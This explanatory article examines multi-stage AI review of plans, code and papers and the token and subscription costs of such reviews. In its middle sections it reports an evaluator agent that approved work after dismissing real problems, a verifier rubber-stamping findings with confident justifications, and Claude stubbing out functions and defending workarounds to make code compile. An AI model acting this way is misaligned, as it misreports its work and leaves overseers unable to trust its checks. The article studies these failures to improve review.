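Suppose the plan for the business-day function is based on the false assumption that Korea's public holidays all fall on the same dates every year. Liberation Day is always on 15 August, but Lunar New Year fell on 29 January in 2025 and on 17 February in 2026. A reviewer of the plan might notice the error, which can be fixed at that stage by changing one sentence. If the reviewer misses it, the model writes code with a fixed list of dates. The next reviewer, given the code and the plan, finds that they agree and passes the code. The tests pass too, because the model wrote them from the same plan. A final reviewer who is also given the plan has no new reason to object. The following year the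 function gives wrong deadlines around Lunar New Year, and someone has to correct the code, the tests and every deadline already sent out.

A late reviewer is more likely to catch this if it receives the user's request without the plan, because it must then judge for itself whether a fixed list is right.

Errors are easiest to fix in the plan, but models may be poor at judging plans. Baig and colleagues found that most models performed close to chance when choosing between research proposals, although a false statement about holidays should be easier to spot than an unpromising project.

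Reviewing a plan can also introduce an error. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a procedure in which a reviewer examines a plan or code and a critic checks the review before the main agent changes anything. One task was to add an option to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. An agent working without review did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In the reviewed version, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent then added a `read()` method that nobody had requested and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed the tests.

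For the middle stage, Quilt recommends in a blog post reviewing parts that each have a stated purpose and a result that can be checked, such as a function with its tests. Reviewing every file as it is written gives the reviewer fragments without a purpose, while waiting until the end lets later steps build on early errors. Quilt gives no measurements and notes that nobody has published how cost and missed defects vary with the size of the part.

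### Two reviews of one paper

Song used fresh sessions to review the draft of *Cross-Context Review* itself. A session that had not seen the conversation in which the draft was written found 15 errors, including two critical ones where the abstract and the results tables gave different numbers. After these errors were corrected, another fresh session checked the references and found 10 more. Three entries had invented co-authors, four had wrong initials, and three cited works were missing from the reference list.

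The second result shows that a review can find many errors and still miss a whole class of them. The later session had a narrower assignment as well as a clean context, so the result doesn't show that the clean context was why it found those errors. The session that wrote the draft might have found the same errors if Song had asked it to check the references.

The two counts also can't tell us how many errors were left. If two reviewers read the same uncorrected draft, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate:

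total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If one reviewer found 15 errors, the other found 10, and 5 of these were the same, the estimated total would be 30. The reviewers would have found 20 between them, so about 10 would remain. Song corrected the first 15 errors before the second review, so there is no overlap from which to estimate a total. The formula would also underestimate the total for two instances of one model, because they tend to miss the same errors.

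The first published version still contained errors. It credited Tsui with two figures that aren't in Tsui's paper, misdescribed another study, still had mistakes in its author lists, and kept the mistaken claim about the ranking in all three runs. Song later found the citation errors by checking every citation against its source. A reviewer with only the manuscript can notice that the abstract contradicts a table, but it needs the sources and the data to catch errors like these.

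### A verifier that confirmed everything

Adding review stages doesn't help if each stage just approves the one before it. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot with three roles, all filled by Claude Opus 4.6. A worker reviewed three of the artifacts with planted errors and reported 15 findings. A verifier read each finding and the worker's reasoning, then confirmed or rejected the finding. A director made the final decision on the confirmed findings.

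The verifier confirmed all 15 findings and the director accepted them, so the F1 stayed at 32.9%. Because the three artifacts contained 15 planted errors, that score means only about 5 of the findings matched one. The verifier must have confirmed about ten findings that the scoring program counted as false positives. Song judged some of the findings borderline or arguable, but the verifier wrote confident justifications for those too.

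Song concludes that the extra roles failed because the later stages could see the earlier conclusions. This is plausible, but the pilot never tested a verifier that couldn't see the worker's reasoning. The pilot was also very small, and in the later study of cross-model review Song declines to rely on its conclusion.

A verifier needs to see a finding to check it, but not the argument for it. It could receive only the location and the alleged fault, with an instruction to produce an input that makes the code fail, so that nobody could mistake a fluent justification for confirmation. The session that checked the paper's references had a similar advantage, because its task was to check the entries rather than approve someone else's verdict.

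### Builds with separate evaluators

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes how Anthropic built complete applications with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would.

Rajasekaran told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread into the code. In the first version of the system, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. For a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. Reviewing the proposal catches some misunderstandings early, but the evaluator later tests the code against criteria it helped set, so a mistake in the criteria could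 survive both checks.

The first test was to build a tool for making retro video games. The three-agent system cost about $200, compared with $9 for a single agent. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. This difference can't all be credited to the evaluator, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and the system spent more than 20 times as much. A fairer test would give the single agent the same budget.

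Anthropic's evaluator was lenient in early runs, even though it had a separate context. It identified real problems, then argued that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, and needed several rounds of this to get reasonable results. Rajasekaran still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

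When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature reviews and kept an evaluation at the end. The revised setup built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't capture sound. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and that this boundary moves as models improve.

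A much larger project kept the reviews at every stage. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Planning produced a guide to translating common patterns and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Two reviewers checked each proposal for the table, and another round of review looked for conflicts between the guide and the table. Sumner also read both, and tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

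Two reviewers then checked every translated file, and later every batch of repairs. They worked in separate contexts without the writer's reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code would fail. One reviewer noticed that code which compiled and looked plausible would free a block of memory while a library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again.

The translation took 11 days, added about a million lines and used tokens worth about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The post describes three bugs that reviewers caught but doesn't give a total. In a typical loop, two of the four instances were reviewers, but their share of the tokens is unknown. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

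Bun also had an existing test suite with more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the code only after every test passed. The new version still had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code performed an operation inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Rust removes that kind of assertion from release builds, so the operation was removed too. A reviewer comparing the translation with the original could easily approve such a line, just as a reviewer could approve a fixed list of holidays because it matches the plan.

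Another regression came from a handoff between stages. The translated code contained a temporary value of 64 where the original had used 2,048 or more. According to a comment in the code, a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

Sumner also had to change what the reviewers looked for. When the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

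### How verification fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines seven popular systems in which several agents share a task. Inadequate verification is one of its three main categories of failure, along with poor system design and misunderstandings between agents. According to a summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time, and adding a check against the overall objective improved results by 15.6%. Current models should fail less often.

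These failures can be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so people find the fault only by inspecting the output. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another arrangement, agents criticized one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

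Qiu and Gill call this kind of agreement "false consensus". In one of their code reviews, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Across 100 pull requests, the reviewer and critic together had an F1 of 45.7%, compared with 49.5% for a single reviewer.

Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to either quote code that contradicted a finding or label its objection a concern. The reviewer had to answer each concern with code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 53.3%. Qiu and Gill wrote these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new code.

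Their experiments also show that a separate reviewer may add little to the finished work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems whether it had no review, reviewed its own code or had one separate reviewer. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%. Only the more elaborate procedures did better, with the reviewer and critic raising the figure to 87%. On 500 real software issues, the reviewer and critic raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more issues, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

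Verification can also fail for purely technical reasons. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system to search for a proof of an open problem about communication over unreliable channels. The system accepted a proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. Three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The most expensive run cost $3,517 and never produced an attempt that reached the verifiers.

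The other two runs sent them twelve attempts. In ten, Claude's reply was unreadable or the call failed, and the system recorded a rejection. It would have rejected even a correct proof, and the output didn't show the operator that anything had gone wrong. In three cases Gemini approved a claimed solution that GPT-5.4 rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution each time. No expert examined the disputed proofs, and Xu and colleagues can't tell whether a second model was needed or a second Gemini review would have been enough.

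The same system saved mathematical statements for later attempts, and 24 of the 93 came from the verifiers' criticisms. One verifier had worked out that p = 3/7 follows from a particular equation, and the system stored this as a separate result without recording that it came from a criticism of a rejected proof. Later attempts retrieved 21 of the 24, although Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did harm. Findings in a staged review could lose their context in the same way if they pass to the next stage without the version of the work they refer to.

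### When to stop

A reviewer can nearly always find something else to say, so the simplest rule is to set the number of rounds in advance. In Song's follow-up study, a second round with questions and answers produced 62% more false positives, which suggests keeping that number low. Qiu and Gill allow at most five exchanges between reviewer and critic on each version, and accept the work immediately if neither finds flaws on the first pass. Earlier versions are also worth keeping, because in website design experiments at Anthropic with 5 to 15 rounds, Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A limit on rounds controls the cost, but reaching it doesn't show that the work is correct.

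Better evidence comes from a test whose answer doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For the business-day function, this could be a comparison with published Korean calendars for several years. A test based on the plan would repeat the plan's mistake. The test must also have run, so before merging the new version of Bun, Sumner confirmed that no tests were being skipped. The team later ran its parsers on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes despite the earlier reviews. Quilt recommends running automatic checks before the reviewer starts, so that the reviewer can concentrate on faults the checks can't detect.

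Some disagreements remain after both. In *Maintainer input and code review*, the developer jorgegv (2026) describes using a further review to break ties on complicated designs. But another instance of the same model may share the mistake that caused the disagreement. Quilt's rule is to involve a person when the rounds run out or when the agents disagree about the requirements rather than the work. If one reviewer wants the function to skip a company's own holidays and another doesn't, only someone who knows what the company needs can settle it.

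## What a review costs when tokens are billed

Each further round of review produces more findings and adds to the total cost. Under API billing, that cost depends on how many tokens the reviewer reads and writes, and on how much of its input is already in the provider's cache.

### The formula and current prices

A review consists of one or more requests to a model. Its cost is the sum of four terms over all of them:

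cost = new input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price

New input is text that the provider processes but doesn't store. Cache writes are new text that the provider also stores for later requests, and cache reads are stored text that a request reuses. Each input token in a request belongs to only one of these groups. Output includes the model's reasoning.

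The table gives list prices per million tokens at the start of December 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. It includes the older Claude Opus 5 ($5 for input and $25 for output) for comparison.

| Model | New input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $25 |
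| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | None listed | $0.20 | $20 |

Output costs five times as much as new input for all seven models. The price of cache reads varies, from a tenth of the input price for Opus 5 to a fortieth for Fable 5.2. The cache write prices are for the shortest storage time available, five minutes for Claude and 30 minutes for the GPT models. Haiku's prices are for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer requests cost five times as much per token.

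### Reviewing a short artifact

By Song's estimate, a fresh review often reads no more than a tenth of the tokens that the production session holds, so it is tempting to conclude that it costs a tenth as much. Suppose the reviewer reads a 5,000-token artifact and writes 2,000 tokens. At Opus 5 prices, the fresh session costs:

5,000 × $5/million + 2,000 × $25/million = $0.025 + $0.050 = $0.075

A review inside a 50,000-token production session, with the whole conversation in the cache, costs:

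50,000 × $0.50/million + 2,000 × $25/million = $0.025 + $0.050 = $0.075

The production session reads ten times as many tokens as the fresh session at a tenth of the price, so its input costs the same. On Opus 5.5, where cache reads cost a twentieth of the input price, the fresh session costs slightly more, $0.06 compared with $0.05.

The two cost the same when the production session reaches this length:

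break-even length = artifact length × input price / cache-read price

Reviewing the 5,000-token artifact in a fresh session is cheaper only when the production session is longer than 50,000 tokens on Opus 5, 100,000 on Opus 5.5 or 200,000 on Fable 5.2. The fresh session must also read its own instructions and tool descriptions, but these can be short. Anthropic adds 286 tokens to an Opus 5.5 request that offers tools and another 325 for the tool that runs commands, which together cost about a quarter of a cent.

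Reviewing work in the same conversation costs more once the cache has expired. By default, Claude Code keeps the cache for five minutes when a user pays through the API, according to Anthropic's guide to managing Claude Code's costs. After a longer break, the provider has to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. On Opus 5.5, writing 50,000 tokens back to the cache costs $0.25. This brings the total for the review to $0.29, nearly five times the price of a fresh-context review.

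Even then, the fresh session saves money only if the user has finished with the production session. If the findings go back there for repair, the user pays the $0.25 anyway, plus the $0.06 for the fresh review.

Reasoning can affect the cost more than any of this. The 2,000 output tokens in the example include any reasoning the model does before it answers, and the default reasoning budget can be tens of thousands of tokens per request, according to Anthropic's guide. If the reviewer reasons for 20,000 tokens before writing its findings, that adds $0.40 on Opus 5.5 in either session. Lowering the effort setting would save far more than choosing the cheaper session, though it could reduce the quality of the review.

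### A reviewer that explores the code

A reviewer with access to a whole codebase looks beyond the artifact, opening other files, following functions between them and running tests. Each step is a new request that includes everything from the earlier ones. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that an agent's token use therefore grows with both the number of requests and the length of the context, and that caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the number of tokens processed.

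Suppose the reviewer makes 20 requests and each adds 5,000 tokens to the context, counting files, command output and its own earlier messages. The first request reads nothing from the cache, the second reads 5,000 tokens, and the twentieth reads 95,000:

cache reads = 5,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 950,000 tokens

If the reviewer also writes 800 tokens per request, the whole review costs $1.50 on Opus 5 and about $1 on Opus 5.5.

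| Term | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not stored | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cache writes | 100,000 | $0.625 | $0.50 |
| Cache reads | 950,000 | $0.475 | $0.19 |
| Output | 16,000 | $0.40 | $0.32 |
| Total | 1,066,000 | $1.50 | $1.01 |

The same review would cost $4.52 on Opus 5.5 without caching. With caching, cache reads make up 90% of the input tokens but only a fifth of the bill.

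That proportion is realistic. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran four reviewing agents and one repairing agent on 465 pull requests written by coding agents. They repeated this with three models, and 82% to 93% of the input came from the cache.

Each request rereads the earlier ones, so cache reads grow roughly with the square of the number of requests. A review with 40 such requests would cost $2.42 on Opus 5.5, 2.4 times as much as one with 20. A fresh start also saves more here than for a short artifact. If the reviewer began inside the 50,000-token production session, each of its 20 requests would also reread those tokens, adding a million tokens of cache reads, or $0.20.

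Here is what the short review and the exploring one cost on each model, with the production session fully cached.

| Model | Short review, fresh session | Short review, production session | Exploring reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.075 | $0.075 | $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.05 | $1.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.12 | $0.09 | $1.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0015 | $0.0015 | $0.03 |
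| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.12 | $0.10 | $2.02 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.03 | $0.025 | $0.51 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.06 | $0.05 | $0.91 |

These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely in practice.

Reviewing a document can also require a lot of reading, for instance if the reviewer checks every citation against its source. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper contains about 125,000 tokens, so reading one costs $0.50 on Opus 5.5. Checking 20 references of that size, with a separate instance for each, would cost about $10, even if reading the manuscript costs only a few cents.

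### What companies pay

The internet company Cloudflare has published costs for its automated reviewer. In the 30 days from 10 March 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews at an average of $1.19 each. The median was $0.98, and 99% of reviews cost less than $4.45. The average is close to the cost of the exploring reviewer, but this is partly a coincidence, because Cloudflare used older models and up to seven agents per review. Cloudflare also counted the model Kimi K2.5 as free because it runs on the company's own platform. That model processed 11.7 billion tokens of new input during the month, so another company would have paid more.

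Reviewing a change costs more than running one review. Cloudflare's system ran again when the developer pushed fixes, so it averaged 2.7 reviews per change, at a total cost of about $3.25. It reported 1.2 findings per review, or about one per dollar.

Anthropic's managed Code Review costs far more, at an average of $15 to $25 per review, which would pay for 15 to 25 runs of the exploring reviewer on Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, the price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of issues to verify. At Cloudflare's rate of 2.7 reviews per change, a team that runs it after every push would pay about $40 to $68 per change. Anthropic has not published the share of bugs the service finds, so buyers can't tell how many more bugs it would catch for the higher price.

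For comparison, companies spend an average of $13 per developer for each day of Claude Code use, and $150 to $250 per month. One managed review can cost more than a day of coding, and ten a month would double the average developer's bill. One run of the exploring reviewer would add about 8% to the day's cost.

Anthropic also warns that agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when their members work in plan mode. An agent team is several Claude Code instances working at the same time, each with its own context. In plan mode, an agent explores and proposes an approach before changing anything. The multiplier doesn't apply to a single reviewing subagent, which reads the artifact, reports and stops. Even for a team, the cost may not rise sevenfold, because it depends on how many of the tokens come from the cache.

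### The share of tokens that review takes

A separate review stage can use more tokens than writing the code. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) recorded every model call while ChatDev completed 30 small programming tasks with GPT-5. ChatDev is a system of agents that play the roles in a software company. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for the initial coding. The review figure includes repairs, because ChatDev's review stage is a dialogue in which a programmer agent also revises the code.

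About half of the tokens in that stage were input, and the rest were output and reasoning. Output tokens now cost five times as much as input tokens, so output and reasoning would make up more than 80% of the stage's cost, even before any discount for caching. Shorter replies would therefore have saved ChatDev more money than shorter prompts.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues measured an even larger share, with review taking about 85% of the tokens for each of their three models and repair taking the rest. Their total excludes the work of writing the pull requests, and their system ran four reviewers for each repairing agent. Review should take a much lower share in a project that also spends tokens on writing the code and runs only one reviewer.

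Coding agents that work alone use tokens differently. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), editing took 48.9% of the tokens in Trae and 45.2% in OpenHands. SWE-Agent used 51.2% on running code and 47.4% on editing. These studies don't establish a general figure for review's share of tokens, because that share depends mainly on how many reviewers a system has and how long their exchanges are.

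Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also found that the size of the change mattered most to what a review cost. Doubling the number of changed lines went with 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model, so a large change uses fewer tokens per line than a small one. If that relation holds when someone splits a change in two, reviewing the halves separately would take 32% to 60% more tokens than reviewing the whole. That increase is modest if reviewing a task part by part stops an early error from spreading.

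Reviews also cost more when the code was poorly structured, as measured by CodeHealth, an automated score from 1 to 10 based on known signs of hard-to-maintain code. Reviewing a typical change to healthy code used 22% to 35% fewer tokens than reviewing an equally large change to unhealthy code. The reviewers made more requests on unhealthy code but did not write more comments. Most of the difference seems to come from long files. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one, and the effect of the score disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

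Some reviews cost more than they need to. One reviewing agent used 1.8 million input tokens on an ordinary change because its tools returned the contents of huge machine-generated files. At Opus 5.5's input price, that would be $7.20 without caching. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues noticed the problem during data collection, limited the length of lines the tools could return, and repeated the reviews of the 67 affected pull requests. With one of the three models, a safeguard stopped at least one review on each of 103 pull requests, nearly always because the agent had gone into a spiral. The median total for these pull requests was 2.6 times as high as for the others. Capping the number of requests and the size of tool results protects against both problems.

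### Discounts and cheaper reviewers

Anthropic and Google charge half price for batch requests, which they process when they have capacity. OpenAI also has a half-price tier. In addition, it takes 30% off the newest models' prices for background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if they can wait up to eight.

Batches suit a reviewer that reads an artifact once and replies. The short review on Opus 5.5 would cost $0.03 in a batch instead of $0.06. At 10,000 reviews a month, a company would save about $300 a month. Batches are a poor fit for a reviewer that explores, because each request depends on the previous result and the reviewer would have to wait in the queue 20 times. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount in its hosted agent service, on the grounds that agent sessions are interactive.

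Using a cheaper model saves more. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for both input and output, so the exploring review would cost about three cents. Anthropic's cost guide suggests Haiku for simple subagent tasks and the mid-priced Sonnet for members of agent teams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 over the more expensive Fable as a starting point for most everyday coding.

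But the exploring review costs $1.01, so no change to it can save more than that. A weaker reviewer may also miss more errors, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Song's experiment, and one extra missed error can easily cost more than a dollar.

Cloudflare limits costs by matching the model to the task. The strongest models coordinate the review and write the final comment, while mid-priced models do most of the specialized checks. The system also sorts changes by risk. A review of a trivial change, such as a corrected typo, costs $0.20 on average, and a review by the full set of agents costs $1.68.

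### The cost of checking the findings

Someone still has to check what the reviewer reports. In Song's first experiment, a fresh review returned an average of 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. If each finding takes five minutes to check, each review adds 22.5 minutes of work, more than 15 of them spent on findings that match no planted error.

If the checker's time costs $60 an hour, those 22.5 minutes cost $22.50. On Opus 5.5, that is 375 times the token cost of the short review and 22 times that of the exploring one. Five minutes per finding is an assumption, and an experienced programmer may dismiss an obviously wrong finding in seconds. But even at one minute per finding, checking costs $4.50, still several times the token cost in either example. The two costs are similar only for something like Anthropic's managed service, at $15 to $25.

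It can therefore be worth spending more on tokens to save a person's time. If a second model call costs $1, tries to reproduce each suspected bug and removes two false positives, it saves ten minutes of a person's time, worth $10, provided that it doesn't also remove real errors. Asking the reviewer for an input that makes the code fail also saves time, because running the code is quicker than following an argument. Cloudflare gives its reviewers long instructions about what not to report. At five minutes each, its 1.2 findings per review take six minutes to check, about a quarter of the time needed for Song's 4.5.

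Checking also makes a second round time-consuming. In Song's follow-up study, a second round with questions and answers added about 3.2 false positives per artifact and found 0.39 more errors. At five minutes per finding, that is about 18 minutes of extra checking, or 47 minutes for each additional error. A second independent review required 57 minutes per error, not counting the time needed to recognize repeats. A single fresh review in the first experiment required 16 minutes per error. The tokens for a second short review cost six cents and hardly affect the comparison.

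### When a review pays

A review is worth running when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the tokens and the checking:

E × L > T + F × m × w

Here E is the expected number of real errors that the review finds and nothing else would have caught in time. L is the average loss from such an error, minus the cost of fixing it now. T is the token cost, F is the number of findings, m is the minutes to check each one, and w is the cost of a minute of the checker's time.

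The table shows the smallest average loss per real error at which a review pays for itself. It assumes that every review returns 4.5 findings, 1.4 of them real errors, and that checking each finding takes five minutes at $1 a minute.

| Review | Tokens | Checking | Smallest average loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review on Opus 5.5 | $0.06 | $22.50 | $16 |
| Exploring reviewer on Opus 5.5 | $1.01 | $22.50 | $17 |
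| Managed review at $20 | $20 | $22.50 | $30 |

The threshold for the exploring review is less than a dollar higher than for the short one, so a user who expects better findings from a reviewer with access to the codebase has little reason to choose the short review. The managed review would need to find about 2.6 real errors instead of 1.4, with the same amount of checking, to bring its threshold back down to $16.

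Song planted five errors in each artifact, and most real artifacts probably contain fewer. If only one review in ten finds an error that matters, but every review still returns 4.5 findings, the short review is worth its cost only when such an error would cost more than about $226. Tests lower E further, because errors they would have caught anyway don't count as a benefit of the review.

Suppose the business-day function has a 10% chance of containing a critical error like the Saturday bug, and a fresh review would find that error 40% of the time, the rate for critical errors in Song's experiment. If the wrong deadlines would cost $500, the review prevents an expected loss of $20, slightly less than the $22.56 it costs. If they would cost $1,000, it prevents an expected loss of $40 and is worth running. A test with a Saturday date costs far less than the review, so it should come first.

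Some teams skip human checking of the findings and let an agent act on them directly. In the system that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested, one agent received every comment and made the repairs, which added only about a sixth to the tokens spent on review. They did not assess whether the comments or the repairs were correct. Imbue found that such repairs can break working code, so teams have to weigh the time saved on checking against the damage from bad repairs. A good test suite reduces that risk because it can reject some bad repairs before anyone has to look at them.

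## What a review costs under a subscription

Subscribers pay nothing extra for a review within their plan's allowance, but once the allowance runs out and they start using usage credits, the same review can be charged at the full API price.

### What one more review displaces

A review that adds nothing to the bill can still cost something. If a user is going to reach the weekly limit on Thursday, an extra review on Monday brings that moment forward, and some later piece of work has to wait or run on usage credits. For a single review:

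expected cost = chance of reaching the limit before it resets × cost of the usage displaced

If a subscriber has a 30% chance of reaching the limit, and replacing the usage a review takes up would cost $1.50 in usage credits, the review has an expected cost of $0.45. The expected cost is zero for someone who never comes near the limit and $1.50 for someone who reaches it every week.

Without usage credits, the cost of a review depends on how long the user has to wait for the limit to reset. A one-hour wait makes the displaced work only slightly late, but a two-day wait could cost the user far more than $1.50. Usage credits cap the cost at the API price, which the user can always pay instead of waiting.

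*Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* (Nevo, Turner and Williams, 2016) studied the same price schedule in home internet plans. Subscribers paid a fixed fee for a data allowance and extra for any data beyond it. Even within the allowance, they responded to the chance that using more now would lead to charges later.

The table shows what 600 reviews a month would cost at $1.50 each, the price of the exploring reviewer on Claude Opus 5.

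| How the user pays | Added by 600 reviews | Total including the plan |
|---|---|---|
| API billing | $900 | $900 |
| $200 plan with room for all 600 | $0 | $200 |
| $200 plan with room for 300, then usage credits | $450 | $650 |
| $200 plan with no room, then usage credits | $900 | $1,100 |
| $200 plan with no room and no usage credits | $0, but other work waits | $200 |

If the plan has no unused allowance, the reviews cost as much as under API billing. If it has enough, they are free to someone who already has the plan for other work. Someone who bought the plan only to run these reviews would pay about 33 cents for each.

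The formula works for one review at a time. Adding 600 reviews raises the chance of reaching the limit, so a user who has never reached it can't assume that all 600 would be free.

### What the plans include

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists three paid plans for individuals at the start of December 2026.

| | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| Weekly usage, compared with Pro | 1× | 5× | 10× |
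| Five-hour limit | Yes | Yes, 5× Pro's | None for verified accounts |
| Claude Fable | Only with usage credits | Up to half the weekly limit | Up to half the weekly limit |
| Monthly API credits | None | $100 | $200 |

At these prices, all three plans provide the same weekly usage per dollar. The advantages of the larger plans are the API credits, access to Fable and, on Ultra, no five-hour limit. Ultra was formerly called Max 20x. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on October 30 that the price and weekly allowance stayed the same when the name changed.

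A burst of reviews can exhaust the five-hour window even when most of the week's allowance is left, and the user then has to wait a few hours at most. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time assigned to each account, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. A subscriber with 40% of the allowance left on the last evening can run reviews without displacing other work, because the unused allowance is about to expire. But delaying the review of an urgent change until then makes little sense.

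Anthropic also reserves the right to impose further weekly, monthly or model-specific caps on Max subscribers. Some accounts receive a limit reset, which restores a used-up allowance early. Both make it harder to estimate the chance of reaching a limit.

A cheaper reviewing model uses up the allowance more slowly. Switching to one helps a user who has reached only a single model's limit, but not one who has reached the general limit, which Anthropic applies across all models. For a Max subscriber, a review by Fable counts toward both the weekly limit and Fable's own limit. A Pro subscriber who has Fable review another Claude model's work pays API rates from the start, or about $1.83 for the exploring review.

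Users have to turn on usage credits and can set a monthly spending cap, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. If automatic reloading is on, a reviewer left running overnight can keep triggering credit purchases until spending reaches that cap, or indefinitely if the user has set spending to unlimited. Credits bought on or after December 7 generally expire after 12 months. Anthropic has also sold discounted prepaid bundles of extra usage, up to $2,000 a month on Pro and Max, so usage beyond the plan's allowance can cost somewhat less than the API rate.

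A Max subscriber who regularly runs out can upgrade to Ultra for another $100 a month. The same $100 in credits buys 66 reviews at $1.50 each, so upgrading is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 66 reviews a month beyond the Max allowance, as long as Ultra's allowance covers them. The upgrade also adds $100 in monthly API credits, which can pay for some scripted reviews.

OpenAI publishes less about the size of its allowances. According to its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have a single token allowance for ChatGPT and Codex from December 2026. Instant chat doesn't count toward it, and OpenAI expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than before. Users who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits. Code reviews in Codex previously did not reduce what a subscriber could do in ChatGPT, but a heavy round of them could now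 use up the tokens needed for a long research task.

The new limits count tokens instead of messages (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). A message that starts a long review can look as small as a simple question, but under a token limit, a reviewer that opens 40 files uses more of the allowance than one that reads a single diff.

Anthropic's Team plan for companies costs $25 a month for a Standard seat and $125 for a Premium seat, and each member gets a usage allowance. The allowance also covers Claude chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, so using those leaves less for reviews. Large companies often have no allowance. Willison (2026) explains in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic moved its Enterprise plan to $20 per seat plus API prices for all usage, and that OpenAI's enterprise prices for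 Codex have matched its API prices since April. Some older Enterprise contracts still include seat allowances. Under the newer terms, every review adds to the employer's bill, even if the employee logs in with a subscription account.

### Which reviews draw on the allowance

The way a user starts a review can determine who pays for it and at what price. The options for Claude are as follows.

| How the review runs | What pays for it |
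|---|---|
| A subagent or `/code-review` in Claude Code, signed in with a plan | The plan's allowance |
| `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, signed in with a plan | The plan's allowance |
| `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, with an API key from the linked account | Monthly API credits, then purchased API credits |
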